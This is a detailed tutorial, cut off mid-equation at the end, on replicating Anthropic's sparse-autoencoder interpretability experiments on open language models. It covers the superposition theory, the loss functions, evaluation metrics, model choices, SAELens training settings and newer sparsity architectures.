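# Training sparse autoencoders on open models as a replication exercise

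## What a sparse autoencoder is and what the original experiment showed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a large set that it learns in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, apply SAEs mostly to language models. SAEs appeal to them because people can name many of the learned directions. For example, one corresponds to text in Arabic script and another to strings of DNA bases. People entering the field often train an SAE on a small open model as an exercise, because it involves most of the practical work of interpretability research and they can check their results against published numbers. They usually reproduce an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2023.

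### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector. In a transformer, the standard design, every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The numbers these parts compute for a token are called activations, and each number in the middle of the MLP is the output of one neuron.

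Interpreting such a model one neuron at a time mostly fails. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this is called polysemantic, and a researcher who knows that it fired learns very little about the input.

The main proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, and the model is assumed to represent each one as a direction in its activation space. With more features than dimensions, these directions cannot all be at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in tiny networks, one of which had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network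 kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 along each neighbour and at −0.81 along the other two directions. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the −0.81s, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31s. The scheme fails when two features are present together. If both neighbours of feature 1 are active, their sum is the same vector that feature 1 would produce alone at strength 0.62. But if each feature is independently present 10% of the time, a given pair appears together on only 1% of inputs.

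The same picture explains the confusing neurons. If the first neuron's axis lies along feature 1, that neuron has a value of 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. The second neuron has a value of 0.95 for one of those neighbours and 0.59 for the feature beyond it. With only two neurons, the five features cannot each have their own. Real layers can fit many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

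Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition, but its neurons were still polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. They explain this with the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so they left the model as it was and looked for the features after training.

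### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, read from a chosen place in the model (the hook point). An SAE of width $m$, with $m$ usually several times $n$, computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises, averaged over many activation vectors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

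Each of the $m$ hidden units is a latent. Latent $i$ has an encoder vector (row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which detects a pattern in the activations, and a decoder direction (column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the SAE adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to the latent's activation $z_i$. The encoder subtracts the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ to recentre the data, and the decoder adds it back. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets how strong a match must be before a latent fires, and the ReLU turns everything below that level into an exact zero. Many papers, including Anthropic's, call the latent itself a "feature". Keeping the two terms separate is useful because a replication has to test, among other things, whether a latent corresponds to a real feature.

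The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations (all non-negative), weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than inputs could reconstruct $x$ in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. Recovering 4,096 numbers from 512 is possible only if we assume that nearly all of the 4,096 are zero. Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active latents, but a count has no useful gradient, so the loss uses the L1 sum instead.

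With this substitution, the penalty can fall without the code becoming any sparser. Halving every $z_i$ and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and repeating this would shrink the penalty towards zero. Fixing every decoder column at length 1 prevents this. It also makes activations comparable between latents, since $z_i$ is then the length of latent $i$'s contribution to the reconstruction.

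The fix does not remove a second side effect, called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with one latent, an input of 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(1 - z)^2 + z$, which is lowest at $z = 1/2$, so the SAE outputs half of the right answer even though it could have reconstructed the input perfectly. Shrinkage is one reason newer SAEs replace the plain ReLU with gated, JumpReLU or TopK activations.

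Bricken and colleagues averaged the squared error over the 512 entries of the vector but summed the L1 penalty. In code that sums both, as the loss above does, their coefficient of 0.004 corresponds to about 2. Using 0.004 unchanged would make the penalty 512 times too weak.

### Measuring the result

Sparsity has two standard measures. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and a latent's firing frequency is the fraction of tokens on which its activation is above zero. L0 is the sum of all latents' firing frequencies, so an autoencoder with a moderate L0 can still have a few latents that fire on almost every token and many that never fire (dead latents).

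For the quality of reconstruction, explained variance compares the error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, define it in a form equivalent to

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

An SAE that always outputs the mean scores 0, and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 1. Some code computes the ratio for each token and then averages, which generally gives a different number.

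Loss recovered asks how well the language model still predicts text when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ inside it. Write $CE$ for the model's average cross-entropy loss on next-token prediction:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{SAE}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $CE_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activations to zero. If the intact model has a loss of 3.00, the zeroed model 4.00 and the model running on reconstructions 3.21, then the loss recovered is 79%. This percentage overstates the SAE's quality if zeroing the activations raises the loss unusually high, and Bricken and colleagues regard their own figures as overestimates for this reason.

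Good scores on all of these are necessary but not sufficient. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own latent, which would explain nothing. Scores and quality also diverged when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several kinds of SAE on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few latents must give a usable reconstruction by themselves, matched the true features best but had poor explained variance. Another kind, which picks its latents one at a time, improved its reconstructions by fitting the noise from superposition, without finding the true features.

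### The 2023 experiment

Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of 128 dimensions and an MLP of 512 neurons, which was about the smallest language model that had the problem they wanted to study. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. Training a small model for a very long time takes relatively little compute, and a small model probably has fewer features to find.

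The training data for the SAEs came from running the model on 40 million passages and keeping the MLP activations, after the ReLU, for 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion vectors. Training ran for 1 million steps of 8,192 vectors without repeats, so each SAE trained on just over 8 billion of them. Secondary accounts give various totals, but these two are from the paper.

The SAEs ranged in width from 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of the analysis concerns one run, A/1, with 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron. Of these, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The analysis excludes both groups, leaving 3,636 latents. Running the model on A/1's reconstructions recovered 79% of the loss, while the widest SAE recovered 94.5%.

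Many of the latents fire on a kind of context, such as DNA sequences, Hebrew, or base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). Many others fire on a particular token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical prose. The latents an SAE learns depend on its width. The 512-latent SAE had a single base64 latent, while A/1 had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one that was puzzling at first but turned out to fire on base64 that encodes ASCII text. *Towards Monosemanticity* calls this feature splitting. Because of it, two people who train SAEs of different widths on the same model should expect different lists of latents.

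The most detailed evidence concerns a few hand-picked latents. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one of these latents, A/1/3450, fires. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. No neuron is equivalent; the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Subtracting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and pinning the latent at its maximum value made the model generate text in Arabic script. SAE training never uses the model's outputs, so these effects are an independent test of the interpretation.

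"Towards Monosemanticity" says that those latents were chosen because they were easy to analyse. For a fairer sample, one author scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which, looking at weak activations as well as strong ones. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. The sample included only 162 latents and neurons, and the rater was an author, but neither fact is likely to explain so large a gap. Latents also did better in an automated test, in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each latent and neuron and then judged which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

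A control with scrambled weights makes the automated scores harder to interpret. The researchers shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. Many of its latents fired on a single token such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of most of the rest. Yet when Claude predicted where latents would fire, the scrambled model's latents got a higher median score than A/1's, because a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Human raters still preferred A/1. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites later work in which trained and randomised models got similar aggregate scores in several settings.

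The most important result for replication came from a second transformer, identical to the first except for its random seed. *Towards Monosemanticity* trained an SAE on this transformer too, and matched each A/1 latent to the new latent whose activations correlated best with it over the same text. The median correlation was 0.72, and the Arabic latent's was 0.91. Matching the two models' neurons in the same way gave a median of 0.46. So a typical latent has a recognisable but often imperfect counterpart in a different model.

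Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, recommends reading the paper in full, but his main criticism in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* is that its results come from a one-layer model. With only one layer, whatever the MLP represents feeds almost linearly into the output, so it is not very surprising that its features are linear. He adds that later work on larger models bore out the results.

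Anthropic put browsable pages for all of A/1's latents online, but the transformer is not public, so a learner cannot feed text through it or measure a correlation with latent A/1/3450. The learner has to reproduce the method and the general pattern of results on another model. Nanda did this in a comment published alongside the paper, using an open one-layer model whose neurons have a smoother activation function (GELU). A significant fraction of his latents were interpretable, but more than half belonged to a cluster that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all the latents in that cluster shared a single encoder direction, which he could not interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later trained on GELU-1L, also a one-layer GELU model, as the closest direct comparison to Anthropic's.

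## Choosing a result, a model and a standard of success

A learner has to run Anthropic's method on a different model, and the choice of model determines what the exercise can test. The options fall into roughly four levels of difficulty. The easiest uses artificial data whose features the learner already knows. The second uses language models with one or a few layers. The third uses models such as GPT-2 small and the Pythia family, for which other people have published SAEs, and the hardest uses models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

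### From toy data to a 3-billion-parameter model

The correct directions are known only for artificial data. The learner makes up a set of directions, adds together a few chosen at random to make each activation vector, trains an SAE on the vectors and checks whether its decoder has found the original directions. The usual score is the highest cosine similarity between each true direction and any decoder direction, averaged over the true directions (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). If the score is poor on easy data, the code or the settings are probably wrong. A good score means the code works, but it can't show that a language model builds its activations this way.

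Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge did such experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, before Anthropic published its paper. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) credits their report as the starting point for a second team's work. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so in 2023 independent researchers rewrote it, reproduced the toy results and released their own version. They then repeated Conjecture's next step by trying the method on a tiny transformer with six layers and a residual stream of 32 dimensions, which they trained in about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards.

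A real model has no list of true features, so these researchers compared SAEs of different widths with each other. Some latents had a nearly identical counterpart in a wider SAE. For the rest, the best match had a similarity of around 0.25 to 0.4, which is about what random directions would give in a space of 128 dimensions. At a width of 512, most latents had a close counterpart. At 2,048, the number that did was larger, but they were a minority, and many of the others never fired.

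The replication also explained why Conjecture's charts had diagonal stripes when plotted by width and L1 coefficient. Conjecture's code divided the L1 penalty by the SAE's width, so doubling both the width and the coefficient left the penalty unchanged. Once the replicators removed the division, a single coefficient worked across a broad range of widths.

For a guided start, ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, has free SAE exercises that range from toy data to a 2-billion-parameter model. In an early exercise, the learner trains SAEs on the five-feature toy network described above and recovers all five features. The longest part of the October 2024 version uses SAEs trained by others. The learner loads them with the SAELens library and rebuilds the pages that researchers use to inspect a latent. A later part covers training, with case studies on a one-layer model of simple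 children's stories (TinyStories), a two-layer attention-only model, a model that plays the board game Othello, and Gemma 2B. Every notebook has a matching one with solutions, so mistakes are quick to find, but the learner doesn't get to choose the model, the hook point or the settings.

Nanda's replication, described in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), shows what one person can do at the second level without such a guide. He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on gelu-1l, a model with 2,048 neurons. Training on 2 billion tokens took about 12 hours on a single A6000 graphics card, and the SAE recovered 92% of the loss. He looked at the first eight latents outside the cluster of rarely firing ones and thought six were interpretable. One fired on headlines in title case, another on the word "though", and a third on phrases like "and I",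 where it made the model more likely to continue with "'ll".

This is good evidence that the method finds interpretable latents in a second model, but weak evidence about how common they are. The 95% confidence interval for six out of eight runs from about 41% to 93%, and Nanda left out a cluster that made up about 60% of the SAE.

Nanda's mistakes are at least as useful to a learner. His first few SAEs failed because the L1 coefficient was too high, which left almost every latent dead. He also failed to keep the decoder columns at length 1, because he removed the part of each update that lay along the column but didn't reset the length afterwards. A step at right angles to a vector still makes it slightly longer. He warned that this may have affected his other results.

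He also concluded, too late, that his hook point was wasteful. The MLP writes its 2,048 neuron activations into a residual stream of only 512 dimensions, so three-quarters of the dimensions his SAE learned to reconstruct can't affect the rest of the model. An SAE trained on the MLP's output would have been a quarter of the size.

With GPT-2 small and Pythia, learners can compare their own SAE with a published one, called a reference SAE. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) provides one for every layer of GPT-2 small. A learner can run both SAEs on the same text and check whether each latent in one has a counterpart in the other. These models also have several layers, so Nanda's main criticism of the original experiment doesn't apply to them. But GPT-2 small dates from 2019, and learners who want to find latents for abstract concepts will need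 a more capable model.

Pesjak's *Scaling Monosemanticity on a Small LLaMA (and What Broke Along the Way)* describes an attempt at the highest level. Pesjak trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Llama 3.2 3B, hoping to reproduce the general shape of Anthropic's 2024 follow-up on Claude 3 Sonnet. He found latents for clinical writing, emotions, programming and particular languages. One medical latent fired on both English and Spanish text. When he added a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations, the output shifted in line with the latent's label. For example, boosting a latent for gender bias led to more completions with female nurses and male doctors.

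Most of Pesjak's account is about what went wrong. Many of the SAE's latents responded to commas, line breaks and words like "the". He used another language model to label the latents automatically, but the labels were nonsense until he switched from the base version of Llama to the version trained to follow instructions. At one stage, changing the batch size seemed to make no difference, but the validation code was ignoring the setting and loading whole files of about 81,000 vectors at a time. He does not claim to have matched Anthropic's scale or guarantees, and he notes that successful steering doesn't prove that a latent has a single clean meaning.

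### Writing the criteria before training

Pesjak's stated aim was to train an SAE, find meaningful features and do something with them. That is sensible for a first project, but almost any working SAE would meet it. His evidence consists of examples, and an SAE with 65,536 latents will nearly always contain some good ones. To tell whether a result replicated, a learner has to decide beforehand which statistics to compare, how closely they must match, which features to look for and what would count as failure.

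One statistic is not enough to judge an SAE. Another learner trained SAEs on gelu-2l, a two-layer relative of Nanda's model, and on copies of it with the weights rounded to fewer bits. Rounding to 4 bits damaged the model so badly that its activations were close to noise. The SAE trained on that copy still got a high reconstruction score, because swapping in imperfect activations hardly hurts a model that is already broken. But over 80% of its latents fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, so checking firing frequencies would have revealed the failure immediately.

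Loss recovered also depends on the baseline. Nanda measured 92% against a baseline that sets the MLP's activations to zero. Replacing the activations with their average, which carries no information about the current token, recovers 25% on the same scale. With the average as the baseline, the same SAE scores (92 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 89%.

The gap is small here, but Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, criticizes such percentages more broadly. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream made the model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Nanda replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss to compute, and that he usually reports the change in loss. A learner can record both the percentage and the change in loss. The criteria should also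 include the length of the test passages. Two researchers once got different reconstruction losses for the same SAEs because one tested on passages of 128 tokens and the other on passages of any length.

A reconstruction target also needs an L0, since an SAE can usually reconstruct better by using more latents. Nanda gives no L0, but he released the weights of two SAEs, so a learner can measure it. Evaluating these SAEs is worth doing first because it also tests the learner's evaluation code. If the code doesn't give roughly 92% on Nanda's own SAE, it either has a bug or defines the metric differently, and comparing a new SAE with the published number would be pointless.

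As for features, the learner should name a few before looking at any latents, and should also rate a random sample. Named features test whether the SAE finds what the original found. A random sample shows what a typical latent looks like, which a search for good examples can't do. For a repeat of Nanda's experiment, the criteria might look like this:

| Measure | Nanda's result | Match | Failure |
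|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered against zeroed activations, at the L0 of his SAE | 92% | 90% or more | below 85% |
| Latents that fire on more than 1 token in 10,000 | about 40% | 30% or more | below 10% |
| Interpretable latents in a random 50 of these, rated blind among 50 neurons | 6 of 8 | 20 or more, and clearly more than among the neurons | fewer than 15, or no more than among the neurons |
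| Features named in advance: title case, "though", "and I", the token after "de" | one latent each | three or four found | none or one found |

Results that fall between the two columns are inconclusive. The thresholds are illustrative, and some are deliberately generous. Nanda rated only eight latents, so even 25 interpretable latents out of 50 would not contradict his result. A count below 15 would be hard to reconcile with even the low end of the 41% to 93% range. For loss recovered, the best way to set a tolerance is to train the SAE twice with different seeds. If the two runs differ by three points, a two-point gap from the published figure is not evidence of a real difference.

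### Training an SAE or downloading one

A learner can skip training and study someone else's published SAE. One participant in a 14-week mentorship programme ended up doing this. The participant had planned to repeat the experiments in Anthropic's paper and rebuild its charts from scratch, although a library that draws them already existed. Working out how the charts worked took far longer than expected, so the participant switched to the library and analysed an existing SAE for a one-layer model.

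The project found latents for full stops and for the Python keywords "for", "else" and "import". It tested each one the way Anthropic had tested its Arabic latent. The "import" latent made the model more likely to predict names of Python libraries such as numpy and pandas, as it should if the label is right. The "else" latent did not favour the tokens that normally follow "else", so it may represent something broader.

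One of the tests gave only weak evidence that the latents caught every instance of their token. The participant judged that they did because they fired on every instance in the top examples, but those examples were chosen because the latent fired strongly on them. To find out what a full-stop latent misses, one would have to collect full stops from random text and count how many fail to activate it. This mistake is easy to make with a downloaded SAE, since the ready-made pages put the top examples first.

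Even so, downloading a trained SAE is the better start for most people. In his advice for newcomers, updated in September 2025, Nanda lists SAEs among the techniques they must know, but says they only need to write code that uses an SAE, not code that trains one. Using one teaches people to read examples, test a latent's effect and doubt their own labels, which are skills that carry over to other methods.

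Training is necessary for questions about training itself, such as whether a second seed produces the same latents or why so many latents die. It is also necessary when no published SAE fits the model or the text, though fine-tuning an existing SAE may then be an option that takes less compute than training from scratch. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both methods to get SAEs for chat conversations, fine-tuning from SAEs trained on ordinary text. The two methods did about equally well on their task, so they recommend fine-tuning.

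### Whether the exercise is still worth the time

Smith and colleagues wanted the chat SAEs to test whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, and the test changed their team's plans. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to handle unfamiliar data better, because it could pick up fewer accidental patterns.

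The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in its training data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

The team gave SAE research lower priority because of this and similar findings elsewhere. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer models towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

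SAEs did help Smith and colleagues in one way, by quickly exposing flaws in their dataset, such as differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on that kind of problem with simple methods that need no SAE. In their companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that better reconstruction may not make an SAE more useful for real tasks, so a learner could match every published statistic and still not have a useful SAE.

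Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to drawing conclusions about SAEs from the probing test. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because the test measures whether relying on a few concepts helps a classifier. Nanda replied that the whole record had changed his mind, including failures on several other tasks, known flaws in SAEs and the shortage of convincing successes. Marks seems right about what that one experiment can show, but the shortage of successes is harder to dismiss. Their remaining disagreement is fairly small, since Marks was already treating SAEs as a kind of clustering method and Nanda still values them for suggesting hypotheses.

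Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from late 2026, questions the reason for using SAEs. It argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job. By contrast, Anthropic's 2023 experiment found the typical neuron uninterpretable.

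Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on the chosen thresholds. The models are also very different, so both results could be right. But other work supports him. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study also from Goodfire, reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, though they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

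This makes the comparison with neurons more important for a learner. In 2023 it was almost safe to assume that latents would score higher than neurons, but on a recent model they might not, so a replication with blind ratings of both would be informative.

Nanda also separates learning from research in his advice from September 2025. He describes the run of papers making small improvements to SAEs as the tail end of a fad and discourages people from adding to it. But he tells beginners not to worry about fads or novelty in their first projects, which he thinks should last one to five days each. That is enough time for a 12-hour run on a one-layer model, and for repeating it after a mistake, but not for a project like Pesjak's, in which a single job could run for 48 hours and then fail because it ran out of memory.

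Anthropic has moved in a similar direction to Google DeepMind. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how models work by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less of it. The team therefore wants better ways of inspecting activations directly. This weakens the case for becoming an SAE specialist, but such work still needs people who can collect activations and test what they mean.

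Natural language autoencoders are one of the newer alternatives to sparse autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They have released training code and trained versions for popular open models. But training one requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, so it is a much more demanding first project than training a sparse autoencoder, which has only one hidden layer.

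Research on SAEs also continues. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, and calls SAEs a valuable tool. Replications have occasionally contributed to this research. Nanda's observation that his rarely firing latents shared an encoder direction was a starting point for a later note on dying features in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. After three years of work on the method, few learners should expect their replications to do the same.

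Coding agents have probably changed the exercise more than any of these debates. An agent can now write the whole pipeline, including the charts that took up so much of the mentorship project, so a working pipeline is weak evidence of what its owner has learned. The learner still has to decide what to measure and notice when a number is wrong. Pesjak's faulty validation code ran without errors and produced believable curves, and an agent's code can fail in the same way. One easy precaution is to run the agent's pipeline first on toy data, where the learner knows the right answer. Another is to change one setting drastically, such as the batch size or the L1 coefficient, and check that the results change too.

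## Setting up and running a first training job in SAELens

SAELens is an open-source Python library that handles the whole training job, from reading text to saving the trained SAE. The example in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* uses tiny-stories-1L-21M, a one-layer TinyStories model. Most of the example's training settings match a recipe that Anthropic published in April 2024, six months after the original experiment. That recipe differs from the 2023 method, so following it won't replicate the method exactly.

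### From text to a saved SAE

The run uses a copy of the TinyStories dataset already split into tokens. SAELens streams it from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, so the learner doesn't have to download it all first. The tokens must come from the model's own tokeniser. If they came from another one, the model's input would usually be gibberish, and the run would continue without an error.

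The language model, whose weights stay fixed, processes 16 passages at a time, each 256 tokens long. The hook point is `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, the output of the model's only MLP, where each token has a vector of 1,024 numbers. One pass gives 16 × 256 = 4,096 vectors, which the library flattens into a table with one row per token.

Tokens from the same passage tend to have similar activations, so SAELens collects the activation vectors in a buffer before training the SAE on them. It fills the buffer, shuffles it, uses half the vectors in batches and then refills it. By the formula in SAELens' example for custom models, the tutorial's settings give a buffer of 262,144 vectors, so a batch draws on about a thousand passages instead of 16.

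It is unclear how much the shuffling helps. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* ranks it last of five ingredients and says it may not matter at all, but that ranking comes from quick experiments on one small model. Reusing activations also seems to do little harm. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that quality depends mainly on how many different activations the SAE sees. That finding matters more for storage than for this run.

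The trainer then normalises the vectors by multiplying them all by one constant, chosen so that their average length is the square root of the number of dimensions (here √1,024 = 32). Anthropic introduced this so that an L1 coefficient would mean the same thing for models of different sizes. Scaling the data by $s$ multiplies the squared error by $s^2$ but the L1 penalty only by $s$. If the raw vectors had an average length of 8, then $s$ would be 4, and a coefficient of 5 on the scaled data would act like 1.25 on the raw data. Keeping the coefficient at 5 with normalisation off would therefore make the penalty four times too strong.

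The SAE then encodes and decodes the batch, and Adam, the standard optimiser, adjusts its weights to reduce the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\|_2$$

Here $d_i$ is latent $i$'s decoder direction. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, so rescaling can no longer lower the penalty. The decoder columns can therefore have any length, which rules out Nanda's mistake in keeping them at length 1.

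During training, SAELens sends measurements to Weights & Biases, a service that plots them. The measurements include sparsity, squared error, explained variance and the number of dead latents. At the end, one command saves the SAE to disk.

### What the tutorial's settings do

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `training_tokens` | 122,880,000 | 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens |
| `context_size` | 256 | length of the passages the model reads |
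| `d_in` | 1,024 | length of the vectors at the hook point |
| `d_sae` | 16,384 | width of the SAE, 16 latents per input dimension |
| `apply_b_dec_to_input` | True | subtracts the decoder bias before encoding |
| `l1_coefficient` | 5 | final value of λ |
| `l1_warm_up_steps` | 1,500 | raises λ from zero over the first 5% of training |
| `lr` | 0.00005 | learning rate, the size of Adam's adjustments |
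| `lr_decay_steps` | 6,000 | lowers the learning rate over the last 20% |
| `dtype` | float32 | stores each number in 32 bits |
| `seed` | 42 | fixes the random initialisation |
| `n_checkpoints` | 0 | saves nothing until the end |

The encoder and decoder matrices each have 1,024 × 16,384 entries, or about 16.8 million. With the biases, the SAE has about 33.6 million parameters, more than the 21 million given in the language model's name.

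The L1 coefficient affects the result most visibly. When Anthropic raised it from 2 to 5 to 10 on a one-layer model, L0 fell from about 100 to 39 to 20, and loss recovered fell from 98% to 96% to 91%. Those SAEs had eight times as many latents as the tutorial's and trained for 200,000 steps, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a learner should expect. The warm-up is there because a full-strength penalty at the start can kill latents before they have learned anything.

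Switching to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, is risky. SAELens' developers have found that SAEs often train badly in it, and they don't know why. An experiment by the interpretability company Goodfire on Gemma 2 2B suggests a partial explanation. Training broke down when the optimiser kept its running averages in low precision, and the damage showed up on rare, unusually large inputs. If `n_checkpoints` is left at zero, a crash at step 29,000 loses all the training up to that point. That hardly matters for the tutorial, but a longer job needs checkpoints, and the library has been able to resume from one since October 2025.

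### How each architecture enforces sparsity

The tutorial uses the classic design, a ReLU with an L1 penalty. Besides the shrinkage described earlier, this design can't remove weak false activations without also weakening true ones. In the pentagon example, the bias that removes the 0.31 activations along neighbouring directions also cuts the true activation from 1 to 0.69. The newer designs avoid this by separating whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires.

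For each token, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so the main loss is just the reconstruction error, and the learner sets the L0 directly by choosing $k$. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports better reconstructions from TopK than from ReLU at the same L0, with a gap that grew with width. Training also needed an extra loss term to keep latents from dying. TopK's weakness is that it uses the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent.

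BatchTopK relaxes this by ranking activations across the whole batch. With 4,096 tokens and $k = 32$, it keeps the 131,072 largest activations, regardless of which tokens they belong to. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) reports that some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Most of the tokens with very few latents were the marker that opens each passage, which carries little information. At an average of 32 latents per token, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and degraded the models' predictions less.

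Ranking activations across a batch makes a token's latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation that survived in a batch, averaged over many batches. A latent fires if its activation exceeds the threshold. This is a JumpReLU, so SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs. With a fixed threshold, L0 on new text will be close to, but not exactly, $k$.

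A true JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. Write $u_i$ for the latent's value before the activation function. The latent outputs $u_i$ unchanged if $u_i > \theta_i$, and zero otherwise. In the pentagon, a threshold of 0.35 would remove the 0.31 and leave the 1 intact. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalise the number of active latents directly:

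$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

The difficulty is that a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing on a given token, so the gradient is zero. But the loss averaged over all tokens does change smoothly, and its derivative is

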